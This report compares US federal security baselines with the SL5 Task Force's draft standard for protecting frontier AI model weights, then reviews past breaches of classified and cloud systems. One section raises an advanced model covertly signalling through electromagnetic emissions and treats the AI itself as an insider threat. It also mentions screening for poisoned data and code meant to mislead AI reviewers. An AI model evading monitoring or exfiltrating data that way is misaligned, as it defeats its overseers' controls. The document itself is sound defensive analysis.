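Executive Order 13587, issued in October 2011 after a large leak from classified networks, requires agencies that use such networks to run insider threat programmes. Under the national standards that followed, agencies monitor what users do on classified networks, train staff to report concerns and combine information from security, personnel and counterintelligence offices. An analyst can then connect an unusual download with a recent disciplinary dispute, even though neither would mean much alone.

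CNSS supports this approach with controls on atypical account use, separation of duties and closer monitoring of people who pose a higher risk. Most of these measures detect misuse or limit one person's authority. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action could prevent a theft, but the baselines omit this control, so an agency has to add it through an overlay or its own tailoring.

### Secret, TS/SCI and special access programmes

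Secret and Top Secret are levels on one scale, based on the damage expected from unauthorised disclosure. SCI and special access programmes restrict access to particular information and are not higher levels on that scale.

| Category | Why officials use it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Disclosure could cause serious damage | A clearance, need to know, approved storage and systems |
| Top Secret | Disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage | A deeper investigation and stricter storage |
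| SCI | The information concerns intelligence sources, methods or analysis that need extra control | Separate approval for each compartment, and a SCIF |
| Special access programme | Normal protection is not enough for particular information | A small access list and rules specific to the programme |

TS/SCI divides information into compartments, and a Top Secret clearance doesn't give access to all of them. A foreign service that recruits one employee may therefore get only a fraction of an agency's secrets. With model weights, though, one recruit could take the whole asset. Limiting a compartment to 50 people restricts who can steal the file but doesn't make a stolen copy any less useful.

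A special access programme can protect Secret or Top Secret information, and some programmes also use SCI, so such a programme doesn't always rank above TS/SCI. Its rules can be much stricter, though. Officials may require a separate review of every candidate, a dedicated facility and even secrecy about the programme's existence. The Joint Special Access Program Implementation Guide covers the authorization of these programmes' computer systems.

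Of these categories, special access programmes come closest to RAND's approach. Executive Order 13526 allows one only when the vulnerability of specific information, or the threat to it, is exceptional and the normal rules for access are not enough. Officials must therefore consider the danger of an attack as well as the damage from disclosure. But "exceptional" doesn't specify the attacker's budget, skill or access, and programmes for a new radar and an AI model may face different kinds of attack.

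If the government wanted to protect frontier weights with existing tools, a special access programme at the Top Secret level would probably be the best starting point. Officials could keep the access list very short and write rules for copying, output and physical access. Because they would write these rules for the particular programme, the "special access" label doesn't guarantee any of them. The protection would depend on the programme's security guide and on whether managers kept the list short when more researchers asked to join.

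### What outsiders cannot check

A comparison based on public documents could underestimate the security of classified systems. Outsiders can't read the restricted CNSS overlays, the classified TEMPEST limits, NSA's full test results for its devices or the rules of an unacknowledged programme. They also can't see the threat assessments that officials used for a particular system. Some of those assessments could describe an adversary much like RAND's OC5, and some systems may have been designed to stop it.

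The secrecy can also hide weaknesses. Authorizing officials may accept a missing control, and the public rarely sees the document that records why. A strict rule in a classified annex would give little assurance if an official had waived it for the system that held the weights.

An AI company that wanted assurance that a specific system could withstand most top-priority operations would need the restricted requirements, the test results and the list of exceptions for that system. It would usually need cleared staff and a government sponsor to see them.

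## The SL5 draft standard compared with the federal tiers, control by control

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, has begun to turn RAND's SL5 into a standard for AI companies. Its draft is public, unlike some of the rules for classified systems. The task force wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, so readers can compare it directly with the federal baselines.

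Six of the ten controls compared below are in neither civilian baseline, and at least five of those six are also missing from the CNSS baselines. The draft is therefore stricter than the federal baselines on many technical points. But for vetting staff, approving facilities and encrypting long-distance links, it relies on private substitutes that are weaker than what the government uses for classified work.

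### Version 0.1 and its gaps

According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, about 50 people take part in the project, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip providers and national security leaders. They aim to let US AI companies reach SL5 in the coming years and switch it on "within 3-6 months of choosing to do so". The Task Force says that current best practice does not reach SL5, and thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches it.

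The Task Force issued version 0.1 in March 2026. A web edition, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), lists 43 controls in ten families. Its last update, on June 4, kept the version number, and no later version appears to exist. The controls cover only measures with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and a vetted workforce. A company can tighten its login rules in a week, but it can't add shielding to a finished data centre or new security features to a chip already in production. The Task Force argues that companies must start on these measures now if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

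SL5 may therefore require many controls that the draft omits. AC-2(12), on monitoring accounts for atypical usage, isn't among the draft's 43 controls, but the Task Force expects most controls from existing high-security baselines to apply as well. It plans to build the complete standard on IL6 and to publish a detailed mapping in a later revision. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, that a developer could introduce within six to twelve months. That is about six times as many as in the SL5 draft, although SL3 is a lower level, meant to stop criminals and insiders.

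Mapping the draft to the federal tiers will take some care because it cites the 2014 edition of CNSSI 1253, which CNSS replaced in 2022, and because it combines two tiers. Its computer controls start from IL6, which covers information up to Secret, and its building rules come from ICD 705, which governs rooms for SCI.

An online companion, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, shows that the selection of controls is still in progress. It has a baseline, plus overlays for developers who want to make more pessimistic assumptions. One overlay treats the AI itself as an insider threat, another assumes that construction firms can't be trusted, and two more are labelled "Placeholder".

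### An isolated network with enclaves inside it

The draft describes two nested areas. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks, but it may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Any machine with a network path to the protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone, a physical space built to SCIF standards.

The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, smaller networks that hold the weights and host all work that needs direct access to them, such as training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its inner workings. Each enclave occupies a single site, and enclaves at different sites may not connect directly. Code can enter and answers can leave through controlled interfaces, so the enclaves aren't cut off from the rest of the SL5 Network, although the Task Force calls them "air-gapped".

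Suppose a researcher wants to test a new way of fine-tuning a protected model. She can write the code in the wider SL5 Network and try it on a less sensitive model there. The code must pass tests designed with state attackers in mind and be cryptographically signed before it can run on the protected weights. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave, and her results come back over a link too slow to carry the weights in any reasonable time.

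This arrangement would frustrate many researchers, but it leaves them more freedom than a single sealed room would. They can experiment quickly outside the enclave, where a model can also write and run its own experiments in confined environments without full human review of each program.

Incoming information needs a separate route. New training data, for example, first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for poisoned data (examples planted to corrupt the model), attempts to bypass the model's restrictions, and code that could mislead an AI reviewer. They quarantine anything suspicious until a person has reviewed all of it or, if there is too much, a sample. The Task Force admits that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. *Open Questions*, a page of the web edition, lists whether robust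 detection is feasible among the uncertainties that could change the architecture.

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a different design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, with strict partitioning, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and mathematical verification of critical components. RAND now says that such facilities "can be built today with proven technologies", but this claim applies to a narrower task. The facilities would run fixed software with limited connectivity and physical access, and RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Its next step is detailed design and prototyping.

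The Task Force wants to protect training and research too, which involve far more changes to the software. It is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies, according to a profile of one of its researchers on the website of MATS, a research training programme. A mock data centre could show whether people can work under these rules, but testing whether the rules stop a state would take a serious attack.

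### Ten controls side by side

The CNSS column below covers only the baselines in CNSSI 1253, without the overlays. "Unconfirmed" marks an entry not checked against the 2022 edition.

| Control | FISMA High | FedRAMP High | CNSSI 1253 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorization | No | No | No | Two people approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must be a specially vetted custodian |
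| CM-7(5), only approved software | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Enclaves run only tested, signed code |
| PE-19(1), emissions security | No | No | No | Red Zones have radio shielding and separately conditioned power |
| PS-3, personnel screening | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed | Private background checks, repeated every 13 to 18 months |
| SA-20, custom-built critical components | No | No | Unconfirmed | The developer builds its own where supplier risk is unacceptable |
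| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | No | Yes | Yes | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave an enclave |
| SC-8(5), protected cabling | No | No | No | Covers all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if encrypted |
| SC-29, different technologies | No | No | No | Two encryptors from different suppliers on each link between sites |
| SC-49, hardware-enforced separation | No | No | No | AI chips keep the host computer out of sensitive memory |
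| SR-9, tamper protection | Yes | Yes | At High confidentiality | AI chips resist and detect tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data |

CNSS builds on NIST's baselines, so it very probably requires CM-7(5) and PS-3. IL6 also includes the classified overlay, which may add controls on emissions and cabling. The finished SL5 standard may therefore differ from IL6 less than this table suggests.

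The "No" entries show real differences between the baselines. Under AC-3(2), for example, a bribed administrator couldn't export the weights without a second person's approval. The Task Force suggests enforcing this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone, which is much stronger than a policy telling staff to consult a colleague.

A "Yes" is less informative, because about half of the draft's 43 controls already appear in NIST's High baseline and the Task Force mainly adds detail to many of them. For example, NIST's PS-3 only requires an organization to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them under conditions the organization chooses. One organization could meet this requirement by checking criminal records, and another by interviewing an applicant's former colleagues.

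CM-7(5) lets an organization decide which programs to approve. The draft has strict rules inside the enclaves but allows unreviewed experimental code in confined environments elsewhere. A federal agency that applied the control uniformly could have tighter rules for ordinary machines than an AI company following the draft.

Some entries in the SL5 column also give little specific guidance. The Task Force tells developers to replace critical components they can't trust, but under SA-20 it doesn't name any. For ten of the 43 controls, nearly all on suppliers and purchased components, it first refers developers to SP 800-161, NIST's guide to supply chain risk. That guide is sensible, but NIST wrote it for organizations in general. A developer could follow it carefully and still buy a component that a top-priority state operation had compromised.

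### How a bandwidth cap changes SC-7(10)

SC-7(10) shows most clearly how much the draft can change a control that the federal tiers already use. The catalogue text requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to test for exfiltration at a frequency it chooses. NIST suggests techniques such as looking for unusual traffic volumes, searching for hidden messages and disconnecting unneeded external links, but doesn't require any particular one.

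A cloud provider could therefore meet the control by using software that blocks suspicious transfers and running a test once a year. The software can only block a theft it detects. If an intruder encrypts the weights and sends them through an account that normally handles large files, the software may treat the transfer as routine.

The Task Force keeps detection but adds a physical limit that doesn't depend on it. Hardware on the outbound link caps the number of bits sent per second, regardless of who sends them or what they contain. Stealing the weights therefore takes at least as long as their size in bits divided by this rate. Two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take 16,000 seconds (about 4.4 hours) to leave over a link capped at one gigabit per second.

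| Outbound rate | Two terabytes | 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 18.5 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 5 years | 185 days |

The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a thief may need only a tenth of the file. A cap of 1 Mbit/s would then give defenders less than three weeks to notice an intruder. That may be enough time if a company reviews its outbound traffic every day, but not if it relies on a quarterly audit.

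A developer with several enclaves has to add up their bandwidth limits. If five enclaves hold the same two-terabyte model and each may send 100 kbit/s, an attacker who controls them all could take a different fifth of the model from each and finish in a year instead of five. Compromising all five would be difficult, but one compromised supplier or software update might reach every enclave at once.

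The Task Force lists the rate threshold as an open question. RAND's suggested SL4 cap of 5 percent of the weights per year would allow 100 gigabytes a year for this model, an average of about 25 kbit/s. A link running constantly at 100 kbit/s would carry nearly four times as much. Either rate could satisfy the draft if the developer showed that it made theft infeasible within an acceptable time.

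All of this assumes that the weights are far larger than the outputs people need. Suppose 1,000 researchers each receive 20,000 words a day from a two-terabyte model. At about six bytes per word, that comes to 120 megabytes a day, or an average of 11 kbit/s. The link would need spare capacity for busy hours but could still be very slow.

By contrast, if a public chatbot sends 100 million people 500 words each per day, its outputs total 300 gigabytes a day. Within a week, legitimate answers would exceed the weights in size, so a cap high enough to let them through would barely slow a thief. Compression would help somewhat but wouldn't change the conclusion. The Task Force accepts that developers need other controls where its assumption fails, and MATS says the project's goal is to protect AI companies' "core internal operations".

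It also suggests ways to save bandwidth. A developer can move data-intensive systems into the enclave, or send out only the model's final answer without its intermediate reasoning. A protected model could also write a short plan for an experiment for a weaker model outside to carry out. These are promising ideas for research, although scientists who want to inspect the full reasoning would have to use tools inside the enclave.

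The cap covers only network traffic. Larger transfers must use encrypted storage devices with physical safeguards, so a person could still carry out a complete copy of the weights. The security of those transfers depends on the encryption keys and on the people who approve and carry the devices.

### Security inside the AI chip

Encryption can protect weights on a disc or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. The draft therefore covers accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models, in detail. The federal baselines have no control written for these chips. SR-9 requires an agency to have a tamper protection programme for its system, and the agency might reasonably put seals on server cases and inspect them. A seal would reveal a crude intrusion but wouldn't stop an attacker from reading a chip's memory.

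The draft would have accelerators protect the weights in a sequence of steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip provider builds a secret identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature and records what it loaded.
3. The chip signs this record and sends it to whoever holds the weights, who checks it before sending them. This process is called attestation.
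4. The chip blocks the host computer from its sensitive memory and then decrypts the weights.
5. It runs only signed code, encrypts the data it exchanges with other chips, and encrypts its output again before restoring the host's access.

SC-49 covers the separation between chip and host in the fourth step. Even an attacker with full control of the host shouldn't be able to switch that separation off. This matters because the host runs a large amount of ordinary software, and a state is far more likely to know of an unpublished flaw in that software than in a small piece of chip firmware.

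Checking each program separately may not be enough, because a compromised host could leak the weights piece by piece by having the chip run approved operations in an unintended order. The Task Force suggests that firmware accept only approved sequences, or that developers merge operations into larger units and verify each unit. It doesn't know whether this is feasible for normal training and research.

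It is also uncertain whether suitable chips will arrive in time. Designers have to include these features before they send a chip to the factory, so an AI company needs to negotiate with its supplier years before delivery. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who ranked such work highly among AI security priorities, with confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, but the ranking came from the experts' scores.

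Commercial products already use attestation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a September release by OPAQUE, a confidential computing company. Its system keeps weights encrypted until the receiving hardware proves it meets the model owner's conditions. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on servers with AMD and Intel processors, but its public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic checks on graphics processors.

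Attestation also fails if an attacker has extracted a chip's secret key, because they can then produce valid signatures. Researchers have documented physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to prevent them. The Task Force wants tamper protection to cover the chip's computing cores as well as the part that stores keys, since the cores handle unencrypted data. It leaves the choice of mechanisms to each organization's risk assessment, so two developers could again meet the same control with very different hardware.

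NIST has released a draft of SP 800-239, on the security of AI data centres, and invited comments until September 25, 2026. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes it as an analysis of the threats and security gaps in specialized AI infrastructure, with basic recommendations. NIST framed the draft as voluntary for private companies, although Mondaq expects the final version could enter government contracts. For now, the draft doesn't add any controls to FISMA High or FedRAMP High.

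### Cabling and shielding beyond the SCIF rules

The draft requires more protection for cabling than normal SCIF practice does. Agencies use protected distribution systems for unencrypted classified lines, while the Task Force requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic between buildings. To read that encrypted traffic, an attacker would have to reach the cable without setting off an alarm and then break the encryption.

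Because these systems are impractical between cities, the rule and the ban on direct links between enclaves could together largely confine work on the weights to one site. In *Open Questions*, the Task Force asks whether anyone can secure long-distance links against state attackers, even with several encryptors in series, and warns that if no one can, the rules could prevent training across distant sites.

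Sending the data by courier wouldn't solve this. A courier who delivers a two-terabyte drive in six hours averages about 740 Mbit/s, which is fast enough to move a finished model, but sites that train a model together may need to exchange updates every few seconds. Developers would need training methods that synchronize far less often, or they would have to put all the necessary chips and electricity in one place.

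The draft also adds full shielding, which not every SCIF has, around the Red Zone and again around each rack of servers that processes protected models. The rack shielding should meet an NSA specification for 100 decibels of attenuation across a wide range of frequencies, which reduces a signal's power to one ten-billionth.

Part of the reason is that the Task Force worries an advanced model might deliberately vary its hardware's electromagnetic emissions to send out a message, an attack that federal emissions rules weren't written for. This threat is speculative, and the Task Force hasn't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels. If a lower standard is enough, developers could save money and make the machines easier to cool and repair.

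### Private vetting

The draft replaces government clearances with five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Only people with SenL-5 may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's disclosure form for clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and monitors staff in the most sensitive roles more closely. Custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

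On paper, this is more frequent than the government's old reinvestigations, but private investigators can't find information they have no right to see. Suppose an intelligence agency has intercepted a message suggesting that a foreign service recruited an engineer while she was at university. Her finances, references and criminal record may all be clean. A government investigator could learn of the message, but a private one could repeat the same lawful searches every month and never find it.

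The Task Force calls private vetting "inherently limited" and asks whether SL5 requires government help. RAND explains that individual clearances, like facility clearances, require a federal sponsor and a need for classified information. A developer of unclassified commercial weights therefore can't simply request them for its researchers. The Task Force suggests classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements, or a new law. Gekker and colleagues also list vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among their priorities.

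The draft also leaves open two questions about AI companies' workforces. The first is how to screen foreign citizens and staff at overseas offices to an equivalent standard, since a company might get good records from one country and almost nothing reliable from another. The second is whether companies can monitor employees as closely as the draft requires in states such as California and Illinois, which restrict the collection or use of personal data. A developer that moved its weight custodians elsewhere might solve the legal problem but lose experienced people.

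### Self-accreditation and commercial encryption

The government accredits SCIFs, while under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager approves its Red Zones. RAND's benchmark doesn't require government accreditation either, but relying on internal approval removes an important outside check. Even a FedRAMP High service, which may hold nothing more sensitive than payroll records, needs an independent assessor.

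If an inspector finds a gap in the shielding of a newly finished Red Zone two weeks before a major training run, a government official could delay approval without worrying about the company's launch date. A chief security officer could do the same, but would have to tell colleagues, and perhaps a direct superior, that billions of dollars of equipment must stand idle. A conscientious officer might well do so, but self-certification still depends heavily on that person's independence. In *Open Questions*, the Task Force asks whether self-certification gives "meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation.

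The draft is closer to FedRAMP on encryption, though stricter. For links between sites, it requires at least two encryptors in series, made by different suppliers and tested to at least Level 3 of the four levels in FIPS 140-3. FedRAMP also requires validated encryption but doesn't set a minimum as high as Level 3.

The draft's encryption requirement is less strict than the government's own practice for classified traffic. The Task Force acknowledges that Type 1 encryptors, which NSA certifies for classified information, meet a higher standard and may be preferable if the government cooperates, since only the government and its contractors have access to them. Using two commercial devices from different makers resembles NSA's layered approach to classified data. But NSA also approves the design in its programme, whereas an AI company following the draft would have to judge its own. The Task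 Force leaves open whether Level 3 is enough against the most capable states.

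## How accredited systems have fared against states and insiders

States and insiders have taken secrets from federal systems at several tiers, including networks for Top Secret material. In most of the cases below, the system's owner took months or years to notice. The thefts usually succeeded because a basic protection was missing or not enforced. An authorization alone is therefore a poor reason to expect a system to withstand a capable attacker, though these cases can't be used to estimate how often such attackers succeed.

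| Case | Tier | Attacker | Time before the owner noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection of military networks, 2008 | Classified networks | Foreign intelligence agency | Not public |
| Snowden, 2013 | TS/SCI | NSA contractor | Up to about ten months |
| NSA hacking tools, 2016 | Unknown, because the source of the leak is unknown | Unknown | Possibly three years |
| CIA hacking tools, 2017 | Closed network for classified work | CIA engineer | About a year |
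| Teixeira, 2023 | TS/SCI | Air National Guard technician | More than a year |
| Government email at Microsoft, 2023 | FedRAMP Moderate | Group linked to China | Days to weeks for the emails, possibly two years for the stolen key |
| Engineers in China, disclosed in 2025 | High-impact cloud services, Impact Levels 4 and 5 | No known attack | Nearly ten years |

### The theft of government email in 2023

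In May and June 2023, hackers got into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an inquiry by federal officials and private experts, blamed Storm-0558, a group linked to the Chinese government that researchers have tracked for over 20 years.

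ProPublica reported that the hackers had broken into Microsoft's Government Community Cloud (GCC). FedRAMP's listing, *Microsoft 365 Government Community Cloud & Supporting Services*, puts GCC in Class C (Moderate) and dates its certification to November 2014. The theft is therefore evidence against FedRAMP Moderate rather than High.

Storm-0558 had a stolen Microsoft signing key, which let it forge the tokens that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key work for government and business mailboxes too.

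Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It also had no alert for old keys, so a key it had planned to retire in March 2021 still worked two years later. By stopping the replacements, Microsoft put availability ahead of secrecy, which is the opposite of SL5's priorities.

SC-12, the NIST control on managing cryptographic keys, requires less than good commercial practice. It is in all three NIST baselines, but it lets each organization define its own requirements for storing and destroying keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance". Each protection the board recommended, such as frequent automatic key replacement, was already in use at one or more major cloud providers.

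The State Department noticed the theft because its analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. The alert had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated anyway. State told the FBI that the hackers had been in its official mailboxes from June 13, which would mean it noticed the theft within two or three days.

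The Commerce Department didn't have that log. It learned of the theft when Microsoft called on June 23, 17 days after the hackers first got in. The two departments used the same provider, and the difference came from what each had bought and how its staff used it. Two organizations that comply with AC-2(12) could differ in the same way.

Nobody has established how long the loss of the key went unnoticed. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that the loss is connected to a 2021 intrusion in which Storm-0558 entered its corporate network through an engineer's compromised device. It investigated 46 possible explanations and still had no answer nine months later, partly because it lacked the necessary logs. An AI company with similar gaps in its logs might discover that a foreign state was running its model but never learn how the weights were stolen.

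The size of the theft is also a poor measure of how well the defences worked. With the key, the group could have opened almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Microsoft believes the group limited itself to selected targets to reduce the risk of detection.

This operation is hard to place in RAND's classes. The FBI and the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency considered it highly sophisticated, which suggests at least OC4, but there are no public figures for its staff or budget. The Board also concluded that Microsoft could have prevented it, so the breach provides little evidence about how the same tier would perform without avoidable mistakes.

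### Engineers in China and their escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The systems held sensitive unclassified data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations. The department's rules barred foreign persons from accessing such data, so Microsoft had cleared US workers, called digital escorts, enter the engineers' commands for them.

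Many escorts couldn't judge the commands they were entering. One staffing company advertised the job starting at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed technical skills as only "highly preferred" or "nice to have". Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

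NIST guidance had already addressed this risk for on-site maintenance by calling for escorts who were both cleared and technically qualified. Microsoft's escorts had clearance but often lacked the technical skill, so the safeguard failed in practice. Microsoft replied that the escorts received training, that foreign staff had no direct access to customer data, and that an internal review checked requests. Session records could help investigators afterwards, but they would not stop a malicious command from running.

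Microsoft's 125-page security plan from February 2025 said that screened staff would escort "non-screened personnel" but did not say that they could be foreigners working abroad, ProPublica reported that August. The Defense Information Systems Agency accepted the plan. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos, the assessor it paid, but not directly to federal officials.

China may also have known a good deal about potential escorts. In the mid-2010s, hackers whom investigators linked to the Chinese state stole the records of more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for federal security clearances. Such records can include debts, foreign relatives and past drug use, so stealing them from an unclassified personnel system can make it easier to recruit people who work on more sensitive systems.

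After the disclosure, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's clouds. The department sent the company a "letter of concern", ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code, ProPublica reported. In September 2025 the department banned cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and required records of maintenance by other foreign engineers, according to ProPublica. The investigation was still open in March 2026.

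Microsoft had used similar escorts in GCC High and, as it confirmed to ProPublica, in GCC. There is no public evidence that any of the engineers stole data or planted code. But a hostile state had years to recruit or place someone among them, and the officials responsible for the systems didn't know of the opportunity.

### The 2008 infection of military networks

In 2008, malicious code spread through networks run by US Central Command after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. Two years later, deputy defence secretary William Lynn disclosed the incident. He said a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and the code had spread to both classified and unclassified systems. News reports pointed to Russia and said one of the infected networks carried Top Secret material.

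The code could have sent data to servers under foreign control, according to Lynn, but officials have never disclosed what was lost. The department responded by temporarily banning removable drives, which suggests that its earlier restrictions were too weak or that staff ignored them.

CNSS issued the first edition of CNSSI 1253 in 2009, so the infection happened under older rules. It is still relevant to SL5 because the classified networks were separate from the internet, and staff defeated that separation by carrying drives between machines. An isolated network for model weights would face the same problem whenever someone brought in software or took out results. RAND addresses this weakness by limiting storage devices and requiring several people to review what leaves the network.

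### Snowden, Teixeira and the limits of clearance

Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access at the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents in 2013. The House intelligence committee later said he had removed about 1.5 million documents, starting in the summer of 2012. Others dispute that number, and journalists published only a small fraction of them. The NSA did not stop him before he left the country.

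The 2011 order on insider threat programmes was already in force, but agencies were still implementing it. Officials told Reuters that the NSA had not yet installed its newer monitoring software at Snowden's site in Hawaii. Soon after the leak, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for administrators. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA still had not fully carried out several planned measures, including closer oversight of people with privileged access.

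A decade after Snowden, Jack Teixeira showed how little technical skill an insider might need. He was a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a TS/SCI clearance. From 2022 he shared classified information in an online chat group, first typing it out and later posting photographs of printed documents. The government learned of the leak in April 2023, after the images had spread to other sites. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

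The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues had noticed Teixeira looking at intelligence he didn't need for his work. Supervisors had warned him, but some deliberately withheld some of what they knew from security officials. Staff on the night shift could also print large numbers of documents without supervision. Vetting, a secure facility and a duty to report were all in place, but the people around him didn't use them to stop him.

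In May 2025, prosecutors charged Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, with trying to pass classified information to a friendly foreign government. They alleged that he had copied the information into a notepad by hand and carried the pages out over several days. This time the government intervened early, but its first warning came from outside the agency, when someone told the FBI about his offer. An undercover agent then posed as a foreign official.

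### The loss of NSA and CIA hacking tools

Hacking tools are more like model weights than documents are, because a thief can use them without the owner's help. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Other attackers soon used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware outbreaks that disrupted hospitals, factories and shipping around the world.

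The public still doesn't know who took the tools or from where. The newest files in the first release dated from 2013, so the theft may have happened about three years before publication. The theft is one of the worst failures on record if the tools came from inside the NSA's networks, but it is little evidence of how well TS/SCI accreditation works if the thief found them on an outside machine that an NSA operator had used.

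Investigators looking into the leak found that another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, had taken classified material home over about 20 years. Prosecutors said they had seized some 50 terabytes of data from him, not all of it necessarily classified. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information, and the government never publicly showed that he had supplied the Shadow Brokers.

WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools in March 2017, and a court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of stealing them. He had worked on a closed network inside a CIA building, and the network held some of the agency's most sensitive tools. An internal CIA task force concluded that users there shared administrator passwords, that the network had no effective controls on removable drives, and that it lacked monitoring of users' activity. National standards had required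 such monitoring on classified networks since 2012.

The task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Investigators could not narrow the range because the network kept too few records. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it, about a year after it happened. The task force acknowledged that if the thief had given the data to a foreign state instead of publishing it, the agency might still not know about the theft.

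### Documents and terabytes of weights

A leaker can do great damage with a few pages. Teixeira needed only a printer and a phone, and Laatsch allegedly only a pen. Nobody could steal a frontier model that way, because even a millionth of a two-terabyte model is two megabytes, which would fill about a thousand pages as text. A thief would need a drive or a network connection, and defenders can control both.

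Output limits would therefore be more effective against the theft of weights than against most of these leaks. RAND's suggested SL4 cap could delay a full copy over the network by years, but it would not have hindered Teixeira.

But insiders have removed very large amounts of data when nothing limited them. If Martin took 50 terabytes over 20 years, he averaged 2.5 terabytes a year, enough for a two-terabyte model in about ten months. If Snowden took 1.5 million documents averaging 200 kilobytes each, he took 300 gigabytes, and a thief might need less than that from a two-terabyte model. The size of the weights helps defenders only if they restrict drives and connections and keep reliable records.

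Weights can be easier to steal in other respects. Snowden had to gather material from many places, and each new search gave the NSA a chance to notice him. An engineer who can reach the weights already knows which files to take. Staff who train models also routinely move large files, so a transfer that would stand out in an office of analysts might look normal in an AI laboratory.

Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira exposed their own thefts by sharing the material with journalists, WikiLeaks or an online chat group. Someone who sold weights to a foreign intelligence service would want to keep the theft secret, and so would the service. The known leaks are therefore a poor guide to how long such a theft would stay hidden.

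### Why these cases give no failure rate

The public cannot calculate how often attacks on accredited systems succeed, because it has neither the number of successes nor the number of attempts. Suppose that attackers have succeeded 50 times since 2008 and that five of those cases have become public. Those five cases would fit a success rate of 50 percent if attackers made 100 attempts, or 1 percent if they made 5,000.

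At RAND's rate of more than 100 standard operations a year each, several leading institutions could have run thousands since 2008. Many would have targeted companies or other governments, and no agency publishes a full count of those that failed against its own networks. Agencies have good reason not to, since a list of failed operations would help attackers learn which methods to abandon.

Successful thefts may also remain secret. RAND's national security experts said that most of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had stayed secret, and even they could not count operations that nobody had detected. The Defense Department waited two years to publicly describe the 2008 infection. A count of known cases will therefore overrepresent leakers who wanted publicity relative to spies.

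Better monitoring can make a system look less secure. The State Department found the 2023 theft because it had bought extra logs and monitored them. An agency that had done neither might have reported no incident. If one tier has more known breaches than another, its systems may be weaker, more attractive to attackers, or better monitored.

Even with a complete list, the failure rate would depend on how failures are counted as well as on how secure the services were. Storm-0558 used one stolen key to reach 22 organizations, and FedRAMP's listing now shows 97 authorizations for GCC, each an official decision to accept the risk. The theft could count as one failure of a cloud service, as 22 failures, or as a failure affecting all 97 authorizations.

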